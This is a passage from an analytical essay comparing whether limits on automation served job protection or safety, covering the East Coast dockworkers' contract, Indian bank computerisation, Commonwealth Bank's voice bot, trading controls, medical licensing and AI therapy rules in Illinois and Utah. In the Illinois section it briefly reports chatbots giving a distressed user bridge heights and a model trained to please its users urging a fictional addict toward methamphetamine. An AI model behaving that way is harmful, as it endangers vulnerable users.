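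On 12 December President-elect Donald Trump announced that he had met Dennis Daggett and his father Harold, president of the dockworkers' union. Trump wrote that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers" (Boak, 2024, *Trump tells dockworkers union facing expiring contract that ports shouldn't install more automated systems*). He accused foreign companies of looking for "every last penny" at the expense of families, but did not mention accidents.

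Trump's support mattered because presidents have used the 1947 Taft-Hartley Act to intervene in port disputes. A strike beginning on 15 January would have been five days old when he took office, and employers could no longer count on him to end it. The two sides reached a deal on 8 January, a day after they resumed talks. Harold Daggett gave Trump "full credit", although Trump had said any further automation would harm workers and the deal allowed more of it.

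Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract in February, Fortune (2025) reported. The parties signed it on 11 March, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*.

### What the contract requires

| Subject | 2018 contract | 2024 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and cargo equipment | Banned | Banned |
| Other new technology | Semi-automated equipment only after both sides agree on staffing | After both sides agree, or after an arbitrator rules |
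| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | No specific rule | Banned |
| New yard cranes | No fixed crew | At least one operator per crane during simultaneous ship and truck work |
| Aims listed beside protecting the workforce | Efficiency and capacity | Safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity |

Before the contract's text was public, Labor Notes reported that employers had promised one added job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in place, and that in New Jersey the new workers would maintain the cranes, not operate them. The signed contract's staffing minimum instead covers operators, and it applies only to cranes deployed after the signing. Existing cranes keep their current crews, so one person may continue to run several of them.

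Local agreements may have added maintenance jobs for union members. But a mechanic who repairs a crane does not supervise its moves, so guaranteeing those jobs would not add human oversight of each lift.

On a new crane, the operator must have control of a container's vertical and horizontal movement when loading or unloading ships and trucks. Inside the stacks, the contract encourages technology that helps the operator. The contract does not state how much of each move the operator must steer, and the two sides could easily disagree about what "control" means when software steers most of it. Such disputes go to arbitration.

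The union also gave up something like a veto. Under the 2018 contract, if the two sides couldn't agree on new equipment, an outside adviser eventually joined them but had no clear power to overrule the union. Now local negotiators have 120 days to agree, and a national committee has another 30. The dispute must then go to an arbitrator within 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the hearing's end. An employer can therefore get a binding decision in about seven months, plus the length of the hearing, even if the union never agrees. This process doesn't apply to the ban on full automation.

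The union can demand an audit of any technology that has gone through the procedure. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The top hourly rate rose from $39 to $45, backdated to October 2024, and will reach $63 in October 2029. Starting pay rose from $20 to $27, and new workers reach the top rate after four qualifying years instead of six. Employers also gave up their share of the royalties, which under the 2018 terms was half of any surplus above a set amount. In return, they got an absenteeism policy and the arbitration route. The Maritime Executive reported that Harold Daggett told members that no-shows had to stop because reliability was critical to opposing automation.

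### The Pacific coast union's bargain

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast belong to another union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which has been more willing to accept machines in exchange for pay and guarantees. It made its first large bargain of this kind in its 1960 mechanisation agreement. The union accepted fully automated machinery in its 2008 contract, according to India Seatrade News, and driverless vehicles now carry containers at Long Beach.

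The ILWU's 2023 agreement set pay at $54.85 an hour, when the top rate in the East was $38 or $39. The gap doesn't show how much automation was worth. West Coast dockworkers might have earned more anyway, since their ports include the country's busiest complex and their contract dispute had lasted over a year.

Automation spread slowly at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, even though employers there were allowed to automate. Los Angeles got its first automated cargo equipment in 2014, and by 2023 only three of the 12 terminals at the two ports used any, the UCLA Labor Center (2023) found. This suggests that the ILA's ban on full automation may cost employers less, at least until 2030, than the fight over it implies.

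Automation at two terminals caused modest job losses, if a study commissioned by the ILWU is right. The study found that it eliminated some 600 of about 13,000 jobs, or nearly 5 percent, SupplyChainBrain reports. The union could not win back in 2023 what it had conceded earlier, according to S&P Global, although the deal set the number of mechanics at automated terminals. Dennis Daggett's colleagues nonetheless saw such cases as a warning that semi-automation would open the way to full automation.

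### Injuries and speed

The best independent review is *Port Infrastructure* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy for Congress. The GAO looked for data and published studies on the effects of port automation but found too little to draw broad conclusions. It relied instead on 34 interviews, 25 of them with ports and terminal operators and only two with unions.

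Between 12 and 22 of those interviewed said that automation could make ports safer by keeping people away from heavy machines. One terminal operator reported two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal, before it installed automated yard cranes, and none in the months since. The drop is too large to be explained by luck, because at 2.5 injuries a month, three months in a row without one would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But GAO did not give the number of months or the hours people worked before and after, and one operator's account can't show what happens at other terminals.

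The safety benefit is plausible, though, because semi-automated cranes work behind a hard barrier, which makes heavy equipment less likely to hit truck drivers or dockworkers, as S&P Global notes in its account of Virginia's terminals. The benefit comes from moving people out of the yard, so it would be much the same with one remote operator per crane or one for every six. GAO's interviews therefore support remote cranes but don't help in choosing how many cranes each operator should handle. A person watching one crane may make fewer mistakes than a person switching between several, but neither side produced evidence on that.

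Most of those GAO interviewed thought automation could raise capacity and efficiency, but two operators, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years. Fog or rain can block the view of a remotely operated crane's cameras when an operator in a cab might still see. A few operators and ports thought the equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself.

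The ILA relied heavily on the claim that automated terminals are less productive. This claim and the union's warning about job losses could both be true, even though less productive machines would seem less likely to replace workers. Employers might still buy a slower crane if it needed fewer workers or less land.

The employers' numbers have a similar problem. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after it installed the cranes, while its daily workforce went from about 600 to nearly 1,200. If the workforce grew as fast as the volume, the terminal saved land but almost no labour per container. The job gains would then depend on growing trade, and a terminal with flat traffic could not repeat them. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025) makes the more general point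 that growth or decline in trade may matter more to employment than automation does.

Neither side used injury data in its public case. USMX's statement on modernisation lists safety among its aims but gives no accident figures. Its reply to Trump called the technology "proven to improve worker safety", also without figures. The ILA said it welcomed safety technology as long as a human remained in charge.

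Dennis Daggett raised a different danger, that a foreign power could hack automated ports and cripple the economy. He cited a gate failure that shut a terminal for hours. The worry is reasonable, but the contract does little to address it because a remote operator depends on the same kind of network as the software.

### Which guarantee ended the objection?

The union said publicly that it was trying to protect jobs. "This isn't about safety or productivity—it's about job elimination", Daggett wrote of the employers' plans. The title of the contract's article on technology includes "Workforce Protection". An employer proposing new equipment must explain its effect on safety, and an auditor can later check whether the equipment performs as promised. But the contract sets no safety threshold, and no accident record, however good, would lift the ban on full automation before the contract expires.

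The crew rule also depends more on how much work there is than on how dangerous it is. The minimum of one operator per crane applies when a terminal is handling ships and trucks at the same time. When trucks come but no ship is being worked, the contract sets no minimum, although lowering a box over a truck is just as risky then. Local agreements may fill that gap. The exemption for existing cranes mainly protects investments that employers had already made, not workers' safety or jobs.

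Bargaining gives the clearest evidence because the two sides settled pay and staffing at different times. The ILA won a 62 percent raise in October 2024, but that was not enough to get its agreement on semi-automated cranes, and talks collapsed over them in November. In January 2025 the union accepted more of those cranes in exchange for guaranteed jobs for operators and tighter procedures. The machines and their accident record had not changed since November.

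In *Rebuttal to Luc Arnouts on Job Elimination Through Automation*, Harold Daggett attacked Arnouts, a port executive from Antwerp, for suggesting that automation could halve a gang of eight while the other four sat in a corner on full pay. His objection surely comes partly from pride in the work, but a union also needs working members because people paid to stay idle cannot stop a port. The ILA is therefore harder to buy off than a group that wants only income. It is still open to a bargain, though, and any alliance with it over automation would have to account for that.

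Some disputes have continued despite the bargain. Labor Notes, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority, claiming that its terminal company had installed cranes at Norfolk without consulting the union. FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 on largely technical grounds and that the union can refile.

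According to World Port Development, Virginia law bars state agencies from bargaining with unions, so the port authority formed a separate company to do it. That company is a member of USMX. Under this arrangement, a contract can leave out the public body behind a project. The suit sought to enforce the agreed procedure, so it is weak evidence that the union still objected to the cranes themselves.

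Job protection was the decisive motive for both the ban on full automation and the new crew rule. Without it, the union would have had little reason to demand either, and the limited safety evidence favoured taking people out of the yard. Congress has also limited grants for zero-emission port equipment to machines that people operate or maintain, which excludes very little because people maintain nearly every machine.

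Guaranteeing a post also doesn't ensure that the worker is paying attention. A waterfront commission estimated in its 2019–2020 report that more than 590 people in the port of New York and New Jersey were receiving over $147 million in outsized salaries, partly for hours when they did not have to be there. One foreman, who earned nearly $500,000, went to prison because colleagues filled in his timesheet for 40 hours a week when he was at the port for as little as eight. The case predates the new contract and concerns payroll fraud rather than cranes, but an auditor enforcing the crew rule would need to check who was at the controls as well as who was on the payroll.

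## Computers in Indian banks and a voice bot in Australia

The East Coast dockworkers' contract sets a minimum crew for new cranes. In the 1980s, Indian bank unions won much more detailed limits on which branches could have a machine, how much memory it could hold and how much work it should do. Ledger machines don't physically injure people, so a safety reason for limits in finance has to concern errors, fraud or market crashes. The union objections that Indian officials recorded were about jobs.

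### Ledger machines in Indian branches

India nationalised 14 large banks in 1969 and pushed them to open branches in places that had none. The number of branches rose from about 9,000 to 45,700 in fourteen years, while clerks kept nearly all the accounts by hand. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984), more than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books. Final figures for the most important weekly return took four to six months.

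The Indian Banks' Association, which bargains for the banks, had agreed with the main union in 1966 to allow machines for certain tasks, but the unions resisted them in practice. The breakthrough came in 1981, when a national tribunal heard a dispute between the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, and its own staff. The bank argued that computers would improve service and make the work more satisfying, while the unions objected that they would displace staff, lead to dismissals and reduce job openings. The tribunal allowed the machines as long as they displaced no more than 10 percent of staff.

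Fifty-eight commercial banks then signed a national agreement with three unions on 8 September 1983, according to the Lok Sabha's *Written Answers* (1984), a record of the lower house of parliament. They signed a revised agreement in March 1987. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) sets out both agreements.

| Subject | 1983 agreement | 1987 agreement |
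|---|---|---|
| Small places | Almost no machines at rural and semi-urban branches, except for management reports or where more than 15 clerks worked | No ledger machines at rural or semi-urban branches |
| Other branches | Machines for listed tasks only | Ledger machines only at branches with at least 1,000 vouchers a day, or 750 at smaller banks |
| Type of machine | One large computer per bank in each centre, no more powerful than the Reserve Bank's | Ledger machines with up to 256 kilobytes of memory, each standing alone and doing one of six tasks |
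| Number of ledger machines | No national total | Up to 3,500 by September 1987 and 5,700 over the next two years |
| Terms for staff | No dismissals, and other work in the same city or town for anyone displaced | Rs 350 a month extra for machine operators |

The 1987 agreement set a workload of about 400 vouchers (slips that record transactions) a day for most machines, and 2,200 accounts for each savings machine. Because every machine stood alone and needed an operator, these workloads acted much like a staffing ratio. A branch with 1,200 current-account vouchers a day would have about three machines and three operators, even if one faster machine could have done all the work.

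The allowance was a small part of what the unions gained. With one operator per machine, it would have cost the industry about Rs 20 million a year by 1989, or about Rs 34 for each of the 594,000 people the banks had employed in 1980. Most members gained job security instead of money. The banks could promise it because deposits and lending were growing by about 17 percent a year, which gave them other work for displaced clerks.

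### What the Rangarajan committees wanted

C. Rangarajan, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, chaired two committees on bank computers. The first, which reported in 1984, worked within the union agreement and still proposed 30,000 machines in 8,500 branches by 1989. After the 1987 agreement the target fell to 5,700. By September 1989 the banks had installed 4,776 machines, and 3,409 of them were in live use.

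The banks therefore fell short of both the committee's plan and the unions' limit. They blamed faulty software, poor support from suppliers, untrained staff, cramped branches and unreliable electricity, along with union resistance. The target fell so far because of the unions' terms, but even without a cap the banks would probably have missed 30,000 by a wide margin. A dispute over the meaning of the 1983 agreement had also delayed the first machines.

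In 1989, Rangarajan's second committee wanted to computerise all the work of the 2,000 to 2,500 busiest branches by 1994. Customers could then go to any free counter, which was impossible while each machine did one task and shared no data with the others. The committee promised that its programme would not reduce the workforce.

Its evidence on service came from a questionnaire answered by all 28 public-sector banks and seven other organisations. They reported much better bookkeeping and slightly better service. Banks are poor judges of their own service, and the survey did not compare branches with and without machines. The Reserve Bank's clearing houses, where the 1981 tribunal had allowed computers, provide firmer evidence of the harm that delay may have caused. Cheques between four large cities had taken up to four weeks to clear and now took about one week. Clearing is easier to speed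 up than counter service, though, so the gain in branches would probably have been smaller.

### How the limits gave way

By March 1993 the banks had 6,249 ledger machines in 2,303 branches but had begun to computerise only 28 branches fully (Reserve Bank of India, 1993). That August a minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that banks had not fully carried out the 1989 plan because they lacked agreements with their employees' associations (Rajya Sabha, *Target for computerisation of banks*, 1993).

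Later that year, banks and unions signed an agreement that allowed full computerisation and networks. By September 1998 the banks had fully computerised 3,668 of their more than 45,000 branches and partly computerised 6,961, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Information Technology News*. The number of fully computerised branches had grown more than a hundredfold in about five years. Cheaper computers and competition from new private banks also pushed the old banks to change, but these pressures had little effect in the branches until the unions consented.

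The Indian limits are a clear case of job protection. The unions' recorded reasons were about jobs, and neither agreement set a standard of accuracy or service that would lift the limits once met, although the 1983 agreement ran for only three years. The hazard test also supports this reading. The 1983 exemption for small-town branches with more than 15 clerks fits the promise to find displaced staff other work in the same town, which is easier in a large branch, but it makes no sense as a precaution against errors or fraud. The ban on rural machines may have made little difference to the banks, since these branches had few transactions and often poor electricity.

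The result of the bargain test is equally clear, because the unions accepted machines in exchange for guarantees. Job protection was the decisive motive for adopting the limits and for keeping them until 1993.

Real human control over the risky steps came from the banks' security needs, while the union agreements mainly determined how many people operated the machines. To meet those needs, suppliers fitted the machines with separate locks for the operator and the manager, and made them print every transaction with the operator's identity and require a manager's approval for exceptional ones.

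### A claim about call volumes

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, introduced an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs.

Commonwealth Bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, while union members said call volumes were rising, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. Both claims could be true if the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but the total number of calls rose by more than that.

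Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week was right, it was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 full-time staff work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would account for all their work only if each call took about 50 minutes. If staff spent 60 percent of their time on the phone, each call would still have to last about half an hour. The reduction was less than one call a week for each of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, but the bank did not publish a figure for that.

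The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes. The figures mattered because a redundancy is genuine under Australian law only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could stay, move to another role or leave with a payment.

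The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports a more specific admission, that managers had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. By this account, the bank forecast demand wrongly. The bank did not say that the bot had failed, and it did not withdraw the bot when it apologised.

Other pressures may have contributed to the reversal. It came during a government meeting on economic reform where discussion had turned to AI regulation, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The union was pressing for stricter rules, so the bank had reason to quickly end an embarrassing dispute over 45 jobs.

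The record test is easy to apply because the union openly fought for jobs. The data test gives an unusual result because evidence about workload protected the jobs. If calls had fallen enough, the same kind of evidence would have supported the bank. Longer waits and misdirected calls may harm callers, but the union did not base its case on that hazard. It claimed victory once the workers had their jobs back, with the bot still in place. The job motive was decisive in bringing the challenge, and the evidence on calls probably decided its outcome. But the reversal did not limit what the bot could do, and the bank could cut the jobs again if demand fell.

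Australian banks have since cut many more jobs. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union called the latest redundancies "savage". Its *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) covers much larger cuts at National Australia Bank, which the union puts at 6 percent of the bank's workforce in less than a year. An argument about call volumes is hard to repeat against cuts on that scale, because a bank can give many reasons for a general restructuring.

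The saving from voice bots is also smaller than their promoters suggest, at least where wages are low. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human call-centre agent in India at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and that of a managed voice bot at 4 to 9. It describes this as a four- to fivefold gap, but the midpoints suggest about twofold. Australian wages are much higher, so the incentive to use voice bots is stronger there.

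### The New York trading floor

Until the mid-2000s, most trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange passed through people on its floor. Brokers took customers' orders to a specialist, a dealer who ran the auction in a particular stock. The exchange belonged to its 1,366 members, who each held a seat. They had more power over automation than any bank clerk, and had long restricted automatic trading to small orders.

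In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, took that power away by adopting Regulation NMS. The regulation generally stops a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue displays, but only if a computer can accept the better price immediately. Rivals could now ignore a price that a person on the floor had to confirm. The exchange automated most of its trading over the next two years.

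It also merged with Archipelago, an electronic rival. Members approved the merger in December 2005, giving up control in exchange for $300,000 in cash and about 80,000 shares for each seat. Many of them no longer worked on the floor and leased their seats to brokers who did. Those brokers and the clerks had no vote. The floor had employed thousands of people and shrank to several hundred.

By the SEC's count, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79 percent in January 2005 to 25 percent in October 2009. It lost this share even though the average time to fill a small order fell from about ten seconds to less than one over the same period.

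Members' wish to protect their income had probably helped keep the old limits on automatic trading, though they could also argue that specialists steadied prices. Good evidence for that argument came much later, when Covid-19 closed the floor for two months in 2020 and trading continued by computer. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, found that trading costs, volatility and pricing errors rose without the floor traders. The panic of those weeks makes the effect hard to isolate, even with other exchanges for comparison. This is still better evidence for keeping people involved than the Indian unions offered, but it did not lead to any rule requiring them.

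On the four tests, the floor's defenders had both a public reason and a private one, and the rule that overrode them concerned speed and access to prices. The owners' payment fits the bargain test, but it was for their business as well as for dropping their objection. Job protection was not decisive after 2005, because no limit survived.

### Controls that came from market crashes

Regulators limited automated trading, but only after markets had failed. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, partly because computer-guided strategies sold more as prices dropped. The next year, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall. The thresholds are now falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in a day.

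On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Federal investigators traced the start to a program that sold about $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price or time. The SEC responded with trading pauses for individual shares. Later that year it required brokers to run automatic checks, under their own control, on orders before they reach the market.

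Knight Capital, a large trading firm, broke that rule in 2012. After a faulty software installation, its systems sent more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Staff had received 97 automated warning emails before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had plenty of staff present but no automatic check to stop the orders.

European rules that took effect in 2018 go further. Firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once and must have staff monitor their algorithms in real time. The monitoring rule comes closest to requiring a human presence, though one trader can watch many orders and need not approve any of them.

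Job protection was not decisive in any of these controls, which pass the tests that the Indian agreements fail. Regulators justified them by pointing to particular crashes, and several have numerical thresholds. Circuit breakers apply to both human and automated orders, so they cover the hazard whether or not a job is at stake. No labour bargain produced any of these controls or could have ended them.

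### What bank unions have won on AI

Bank unions in 2025 and 2026 have mostly asked for a say in decisions about AI, and many have yet to get one. Andersen (2026), in *AI avlastar inte finansanställdas arbete*, reports a survey by Sweden's finance union in which only 5 percent of respondents had taken part in decisions to introduce AI. The union responded with new guidance for its representatives. In Britain, Aegis the Union says in its *AI Starts with Workers* campaign that it does not oppose innovation, and it asks employers to talk to it. Consultation of this kind would give unions much less control than Indian bank unions had when they negotiated the memory size of ledger machines.

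Ireland's Financial Services Union wants a national AI forum and public money for training. Its *Pre Budget Submission 2027* cites research in which 88 percent of respondents expected AI to displace jobs and 28 percent felt adequately prepared to use it. Such surveys measure worry rather than job losses, but they help explain why unions ask for training as well as guarantees. The reversal at Commonwealth Bank, which covered 45 people, is a more concrete gain than any of these campaigns has yet produced.

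The EU's AI Act lists particular uses of AI in finance as high-risk, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness, and requires human oversight of them. It does not cover the whole sector, although the Irish union also describes finance as a high-risk sector under the Act. The EU's data protection law gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by computer, such as an automatic refusal of an online loan. A lender may still automate the decision in some circumstances, but the customer can ask for a person to review it. The stated reasons are fairness and the right to challenge a decision. These rules may keep some reviewers employed, but they would make sense even if they didn't.

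American firms that give investment advice by algorithm must register as advisers and owe clients the same duties as human advisers, but no general rule requires a person to approve each recommendation. None of these main limits on automated lending, trading or advice is based on protecting jobs. In India, Ravindran and colleagues attribute the legal requirement for human responsibility, as in company audits, to accountability and the cost of errors. They expect people to go on selling large loans and insurance policies because fewer customers buy when AI leads the sale.

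## Medical licences and AI that treats patients

Every American state makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe without a licence, and only a person with the required training and examination results can hold one. Even a perfectly accurate program therefore could not legally treat patients by itself. Lawyers enforce a similar rule against the unauthorised practice of law, whereas few financial regulators care who operates a program as long as its output is safe.

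A machine that treats patients usually also needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judges medical devices on evidence, so a good trial can affect its decision. Licensing laws have no comparable procedure for weighing such evidence, so a machine that replaces a doctor's decision needs either an exception from legislators or state officials, or a doctor who formally takes responsibility for what it does.

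### Does a licence make care better?

The usual argument for licensing is that patients can't judge a doctor's competence until it is too late. Economists have tested this by comparing places with stricter and looser rules, and have found higher prices under stricter rules more often than better work. A 2015 White House review reported that nine of eleven studies found higher prices and only two of twelve found better quality.

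Dentistry is a good example because teeth are easy to inspect. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) examined the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with strict dental licensing did not have healthier teeth, but moving to the strictest rules raised prices by about 11 percent. Kleiner and three colleagues (2016) studied state laws on whether nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, can prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Where the law was more restrictive, a child's routine check-up cost 3 to 16 percent more, and infant mortality and malpractice premiums were no lower.

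Two studies support the doctors. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing cut deaths in childbirth by about 7 percent. David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) studied emergency departments for military veterans, where chance largely determined which staff were on duty when a patient arrived. Patients who saw nurse practitioners instead of doctors stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions.

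These results fit together if training matters most in difficult cases or where the alternative is no training at all, neither of which applies to a routine check-up. All of these studies compare people with other people, so they cannot show how well a program would do. But they weaken the assumption that any task the law reserves for a licensed profession is dangerous.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

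The people who enforce licensing rules often compete with those they accuse of working without a licence. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. After salons and shopping-centre kiosks began to whiten teeth cheaply, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop and warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. Most of the complaints that led to the letters came from dentists worried about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

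The Federal Trade Commission treated the campaign as an illegal restraint of competition. The board replied that antitrust law does not apply to a state. In February 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a regulator controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Boards made up of doctors or therapists can still act against an AI company, but they face less antitrust risk if an official with no stake in the profession reviews the decision. The ruling does not affect limits that legislators write themselves, however much a profession lobbied for them.

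### The sedation machine

Propofol is a popular sedative for colonoscopies because it takes effect and wears off quickly. Slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing, and no drug reverses its effects, so under its label only people trained in general anaesthesia should give it. Sedasys, a machine made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, was meant to let the doctor performing the colonoscopy and a nurse give propofol without an anaesthesiologist. It monitored oxygen and breathing, repeatedly asked the patient to squeeze a handset, and reduced the dose if the patient stopped responding.

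Daniel Pambianco and colleagues published the main trial in 2011. Its 1,000 patients received either Sedasys or the older sedatives that endoscopy teams already gave without an anaesthesiologist. The researchers gave each patient a single score for how far and for how long their oxygen level fell. The score averaged 23.6 with Sedasys and 88.0 with the older drugs. Adverse events affected 5.8 percent of Sedasys patients and 8.7 percent of the others, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in thirteen. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare disasters. Even with no life-threatening event among its roughly 500 Sedasys patients, the true rate could have been as high as one in 165.

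The FDA's outside advisers backed Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys sedation machine in May 2009, provided that a three-person team was present, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had objected that the machine lacked safety data and could not manage a patient who lost consciousness. The society welcomed the FDA's rejection of Sedasys in 2010, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

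The FDA wanted data from a control group that included anaesthesiologists. Johnson & Johnson complained that the agency had never raised this before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC. Both the company's complaint about the timing and the FDA's scientific objection were fair. The trial showed that the machine did better than sedation without a specialist, but not that it was as safe as a specialist giving propofol, the service it threatened to replace.

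The company appealed, then withdrew its appeal shortly before a hearing planned for December 2011 (FDA, 2011). On 3 May 2013, the FDA approved the machine only for minimal to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or had mild illness, during colonoscopies and a similar examination of the upper gut (FDA, 2013). An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available. This requirement cost large hospitals little, but a small clinic that used the machine to avoid paying for an anaesthesiologist still had to have one in the building.

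Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Johnson & Johnson dropped it in March 2016. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes this to a lack of demand, citing anaesthesiologists' opposition and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for. AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that only a handful of facilities had used Sedasys, and that a spokesperson for the maker said the company wanted to concentrate on other devices. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions weak sales and a wider restructuring of the company's device business.

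Other factors may also explain why Sedasys failed. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records that in May 2015 the maker began a recall in Class 1, the FDA's most serious category, which gave hospitals already unsure about the machine another reason to wait. Insurers commonly paid anaesthesiologists separately, so a doctor who switched to Sedasys saved the insurer money but gained little. Many doctors had also come to prefer the deeper sedation that an anaesthesiologist could give and the machine could not. The anaesthesiologists' campaign probably hurt sales, but the machine might have failed without it.

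### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois went much further than the FDA had. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy in the state and explicitly bars internet-based AI from doing either. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

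Representative Bob Morgan, who sponsored the bill in the House, said that people in crisis had turned to AI without knowing it and that chatbots had pushed them towards danger. In a 2025 study by Jared Moore and colleagues, a researcher posing as a user wrote that they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. A commercial therapy bot answered with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. In another widely reported case, a chatbot encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine, but this is weaker evidence because researchers had trained the model to please its users in order to see what would go wrong. Parents had also sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after the suicide of a 14-year-old.

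Illinois's licensing department said the law would protect patients and also the jobs of thousands of mental health providers. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, campaigned for the bill. The American Psychological Association had asked federal regulators to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. That request was narrower than the Illinois law, since a regulator can punish deception without banning chatbots that are labeled as such.

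There was already evidence that such programs can help. In March 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. They gave it to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by about six points with Therabot and under three points without it. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which makes any treatment look better, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. But the Illinois law would forbid it even if it were as good, and even if a therapist supervised every conversation.

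To address the same hazard, Utah instead passed a law in 2025 that lets mental health chatbots operate but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is also running a closely watched test of AI in a task reserved for licensed people. A state office that can waive rules for companies testing AI signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The state announced the pilot in January 2026. Patients prove their identity, photograph the old label and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. Doctronic checks a national prescription database, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients paid $4 per renewal at the launch.

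The program may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, but its list of about 190 drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. These are harder to justify as routine than vitamin D or an allergy spray.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state will not enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's program for 12 months, with one possible extension. The state also promises not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a prescription renewal is to be the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a clinician who never looked at the case.

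Human review decreases in stages. Licensed doctors check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. They check decisions for the next 1,000 patients after the prescriptions go out, and then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Some press accounts describe the stages differently, such as 250 decisions for each class of drug.

Responsibility for mistakes is less clear. Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue, and the company must cover any claims against the state offices involved. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, a concern raised by Michelle Mello, who teaches health law at Stanford. She told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for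 AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because the question had not come before them. The state has since had the terms changed to clarify liability.

### The doctors' objections

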